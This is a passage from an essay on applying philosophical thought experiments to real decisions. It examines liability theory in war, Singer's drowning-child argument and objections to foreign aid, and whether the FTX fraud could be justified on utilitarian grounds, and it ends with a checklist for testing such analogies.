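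That strike is weak evidence against the theory. Its victims weren't liable to attack on anyone's principles, and they died because the military misidentified them. Imagined cases that stipulate everyone's guilt or innocence might make officers too confident that they can tell who is guilty. But Kutz's only evidence connecting the philosophy with the strikes is that both became popular at about the same time and that cadets at West Point study trolley problems. The trolley problem also didn't exist yet during the Second World War, when, as Kutz himself says, armies killed far more civilians than soldiers, many of them by bombing.

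Not all of the theory's supporters want to change the law either. McMahan, one of the best known, has argued that changing the existing conventions of war would be unwise, and he also wants torture to stay illegal.

Kutz is more convincing when he points out that a case about one attacker and one victim leaves out retaliation and the need to negotiate afterwards. An army that treats a whole population as its enemy makes peace harder to reach. The rule protecting civilians also works partly because each side can usually see whether the other is keeping it. If armies could attack any civilian they judged liable, each would find many such civilians on the other side and would expect the other side to do the same.

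Anthropologists might seem likely to agree with Kutz, because they spend years learning the context of what people do. In *Off the Rails*, Heywood and Reed (2023) describe a villager in Borneo who watched conservationists load rescued orangutans onto boats for release upriver. Each cage had floats attached. The villager observed that only the orangutans seemed to have life jackets, and that it didn't seem to matter whether local people drowned.

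A philosopher could turn this into a case with one life jacket, one orangutan and one man. This would be a good test of whether we think a human life matters more than an ape's. But the philosopher would be taking the shortage of life jackets for granted, while the villager was complaining about the people who had decided what to put on the boats.

Even so, Heywood and Reed warn their colleagues against dismissing such cases for lacking detail. Writers leave out detail on purpose, as the tellers of parables and saints' lives do, and Heywood and Reed are reluctant to conclude that everyone who finds this useful is wrong. They cite the sociologist Kieran Healy, who argues that adding detail to an idea doesn't necessarily improve it, especially when somebody removed the detail for a reason. They also repeat Joshua Greene's question of whether you would vote for a politician who said that, hypothetically,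 they would drop nuclear bombs on millions of foreigners to save one citizen. Nobody expects that choice to arise, but you would learn something about the politician from the answer.

### From the pond to foreign aid

Peter Singer's drowning child has probably influenced more real decisions than any other thought experiment in ethics. Singer applied its principle, that we should prevent very bad things when we can do so with little sacrifice, to people dying of poverty abroad. He argued that it makes no difference how far away they are or how many others could help instead.

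Dowding thinks Singer used the case properly, because much of Singer's article is about the differences between the pond and world poverty. But he doesn't think a verdict on the pond automatically applies to aid. The passer-by can help the one child in the pond at once, whereas the world's poor are many people in many different situations. If you found a child drowning in the pond every day, you might do better to persuade people to build a fence. By that analogy, we should work to change the global economy rather than give aid.

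Campaigning for the fence is worth trying even if it will probably fail. Suppose five children fall into the pond every day and you can reach only one. If you spend thirty days campaigning, thirty children die whom you would have saved. If the campaign succeeds, the fence also saves the other four each day, or 1,340 more children over the remaining 335 days of the year. So campaigning is worthwhile if the chance of success is better than about one in forty-five. You might still find it very hard to leave a child in the pond while you campaign.

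Other critics think aid can make things worse. In *The Great Escape* (2013), the economist Angus Deaton argues that the picture of a rescuer and a victim leaves out the victim's government. A government funded by taxes needs its citizens' cooperation, so it has a reason to provide what they want. If foreigners pay for its budget, that reason weakens, and poor people lose what they most need, a state that answers to them. Singer himself had used a similar argument about incentives against the survival lottery.

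Leif Wenar's *Poverty Is No Pond* (2011) is mainly about what donors can know about the effects of their giving. A rescuer sees the child come out of the water, but a donor sees an appeal, and the money then passes through a charity, its local partners and perhaps some officials, who may all depend on reports of success for their next grant. Some aid also does harm, for instance when soldiers steal it and use it to go on fighting. Wenar thinks donors need to know about both the harms and the benefits, and that they usually know much less about them than the comparison with a pond suggests.

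Larry Temkin, who discusses Deaton's worries at length in *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022), raises the possibility that donors do harm together even though each does good. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this could happen. A hundred charities work in one country, and each saves a thousand lives a year. They also hire nurses away from the health ministry, which collapses if fifty or more charities do so. The collapse causes 150,000 deaths a year, so the charities together do more harm than good. But if one leaves, the other ninety-nine still hire nurses, the ministry still collapses, and a thousand more people die. Fifty-one would have to leave together for the ministry to survive.

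Anyone who looks only at one donation or one charity will miss this. The same problem came up with Rawls's institutions, except that here nobody wrote the rules or is in charge of changing them.

Defenders of aid reply that these are reasons to choose aid carefully. Brian Berkey replied similarly in 2018 to the complaint that effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to find the ways of doing the most good, neglects institutions. He argued that effective altruists should support reforming institutions if that does the most good. A donor who agrees with Deaton can pay for research on a malaria vaccine, or campaign against her own country's arms sales, instead of sending money that a bad government will use as an excuse. Singer's principle requires her to prevent something very bad, but it doesn't require her to do so by giving to a particular charity, so she can't use Deaton's argument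 to justify keeping the money.

The size of the harm matters too. Suppose a $5,000 donation pays for treatment that saves one life, and the government responds by cutting its own health budget by $1,500. If the government's money does half as much good per dollar, the cut loses 0.15 of a life on average, and the donation still saves a net 0.85. The harmful side effects would have to be several times larger to outweigh the good, and they may be in a country that gets most of its budget from abroad. Deaton himself accepts that some foreign health programmes have saved a great many lives.

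Berkey's reply answers the charge that Singer's principle supports bad aid, but it works less well against some of the other objections. Choosing carefully takes the knowledge that Wenar says donors lack, and in the example of the hundred charities, no donor can save the ministry by choosing a better charity. Someone would have to get the charities to agree on how many nurses to hire.

### Treating a real fraud as if it had to work

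Donors go wrong when they assume that a gift will do what it does in the thought experiment, and people can make the same mistake about a crime. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of defrauding its customers. He had been a leading supporter of effective altruism and had promised to give away most of his fortune. In the Guardian, the philosopher Kieran Setiya related Bankman-Fried's situation to the trolley problem and asked whether we may harm some people for the greater good. Setiya answered that no future Bankman-Fried should be able to justify himself that way.

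That answer may be right, but the comparison takes for granted that the fraud would help charities. Although Thomson could stipulate that her surgeon's transplants always succeed, nobody can stipulate that a real fraud will, and this one ruined the reputation of the causes it might have funded. Before asking whether it is permissible to steal for charity, we need to know whether such theft leaves charities with more money.

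In *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism* (2022), published the week FTX collapsed, the utilitarian Chappell rejects the idea that utilitarians should act disreputably whenever it seems to have good consequences. He calls it naive to add up only the most obvious immediate effects and act whenever the total is positive, and says no sound utilitarian recommends this.

Some people think this caution becomes harder to defend when the stakes are very high. Most of those who think it wrong to kill one person to save five would accept killing one to save all of humanity. The philosopher Seth Lazar therefore calls it "intellectually inconsistent" to believe that humanity's long-term survival depends on what we do and also to insist on acting with integrity.

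But high stakes also make failure worse. Suppose a fraud will bring a cause $1 billion if it stays hidden and cost it $4 billion if it comes out, because other donors will leave. Then the fraud does the cause more harm than good, on average, if the chance of exposure is above 20%. At 30%, the average result is (0.7 × 1) − (0.3 × 4), a loss of half a billion dollars. If each dollar given to the cause does a thousand times as much good as we had thought, that loss is a thousand times worse, and the break-even chance of exposure is still 20%.

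Lazar's point has some force below 20%. The customers' losses don't grow with the importance of the cause, so they make up a smaller share of a utilitarian's total when the cause is more important. Someone who had good reason to be confident that the fraud would stay hidden could then argue that it was worth committing. But the person making the estimate usually has a lot to lose by being honest. Hare worried that people under pressure distort their calculations, and someone facing bankruptcy is under more pressure than most people.

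It isn't clear that Bankman-Fried ever reasoned like this. Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) reproduces an exchange in which the journalist Kelsey Piper remarked that he had been good at talking about ethics for someone who saw it all as a game. He agreed that he had to be, since reputations are partly built on such talk. He also described something as mostly a front, but it is unclear what he was referring to. The philosopher Eden Lin suggested that he meant the idea that one shouldn't break ordinary moral rules for the greater good. If Lin is right, Bankman-Fried had only been pretending to believe in those limits. If he meant ethics in general, utilitarian reasoning may have had little to do with what he did. Daily Nous mentions another possible influence, moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves to behave badly.

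Critics of utilitarianism may find it suspicious that utilitarians always conclude that honesty is the best policy when asked about a real case. But the same suspicion applies to most of these critics, since they also accept that a lie could be justified if enough depended on it, and they need some way to tell which real cases qualify. The two sides still disagree about successful fraud. If FTX's gambles had succeeded and every customer had been able to withdraw their money, the customers would still have run a risk they never agreed to. A prudent utilitarian can say that the gambles were reckless, while many people would object that the money wasn't Sam Bankman-Fried's to risk.

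### Checking a transfer

Someone who accepts that he must save the drowning child, and wonders whether he must therefore give $5,000 to a clinic abroad, could check the step like this:

1. **State what the verdict has to support.** "Distance doesn't cancel a duty to help" needs much less from the pond than "you must give $5,000 to this clinic."
2. **Find out which stipulations hold.** The child will die if he walks on, he can reach her, and she will live if he does. For the clinic, each of these is a matter of probability.
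3. **Put back the missing people and options.** These include the health ministry, the nurses, the other donors and whatever else he could do with $5,000. If adding one of them changes his verdict, it can't stay out of the case.
4. **Consider the choice as one of many.** He may be one of thousands of donors, and he will get another appeal next month.
5. **Estimate the side effects before deciding, and for both options.** Keeping the money has consequences too.
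6. **Ask who supplied the figures.** The clinic wants the donation, and he would quite like to keep it.

The second check can change the case a lot. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the money reaches the clinic, a 60% chance that nobody else would have paid for the treatment, and an 80% chance that the treatment saves the child. If these are independent, the donation has a 43% chance of saving a life that would otherwise be lost. He can then rewrite the pond story to match. He is wearing a $5,000 watch that the water will ruin, he can't see the child clearly, and there is a 43% chance that wading in will save her. If he would still go in, he has a much better reason to send the money than the original story gave him.
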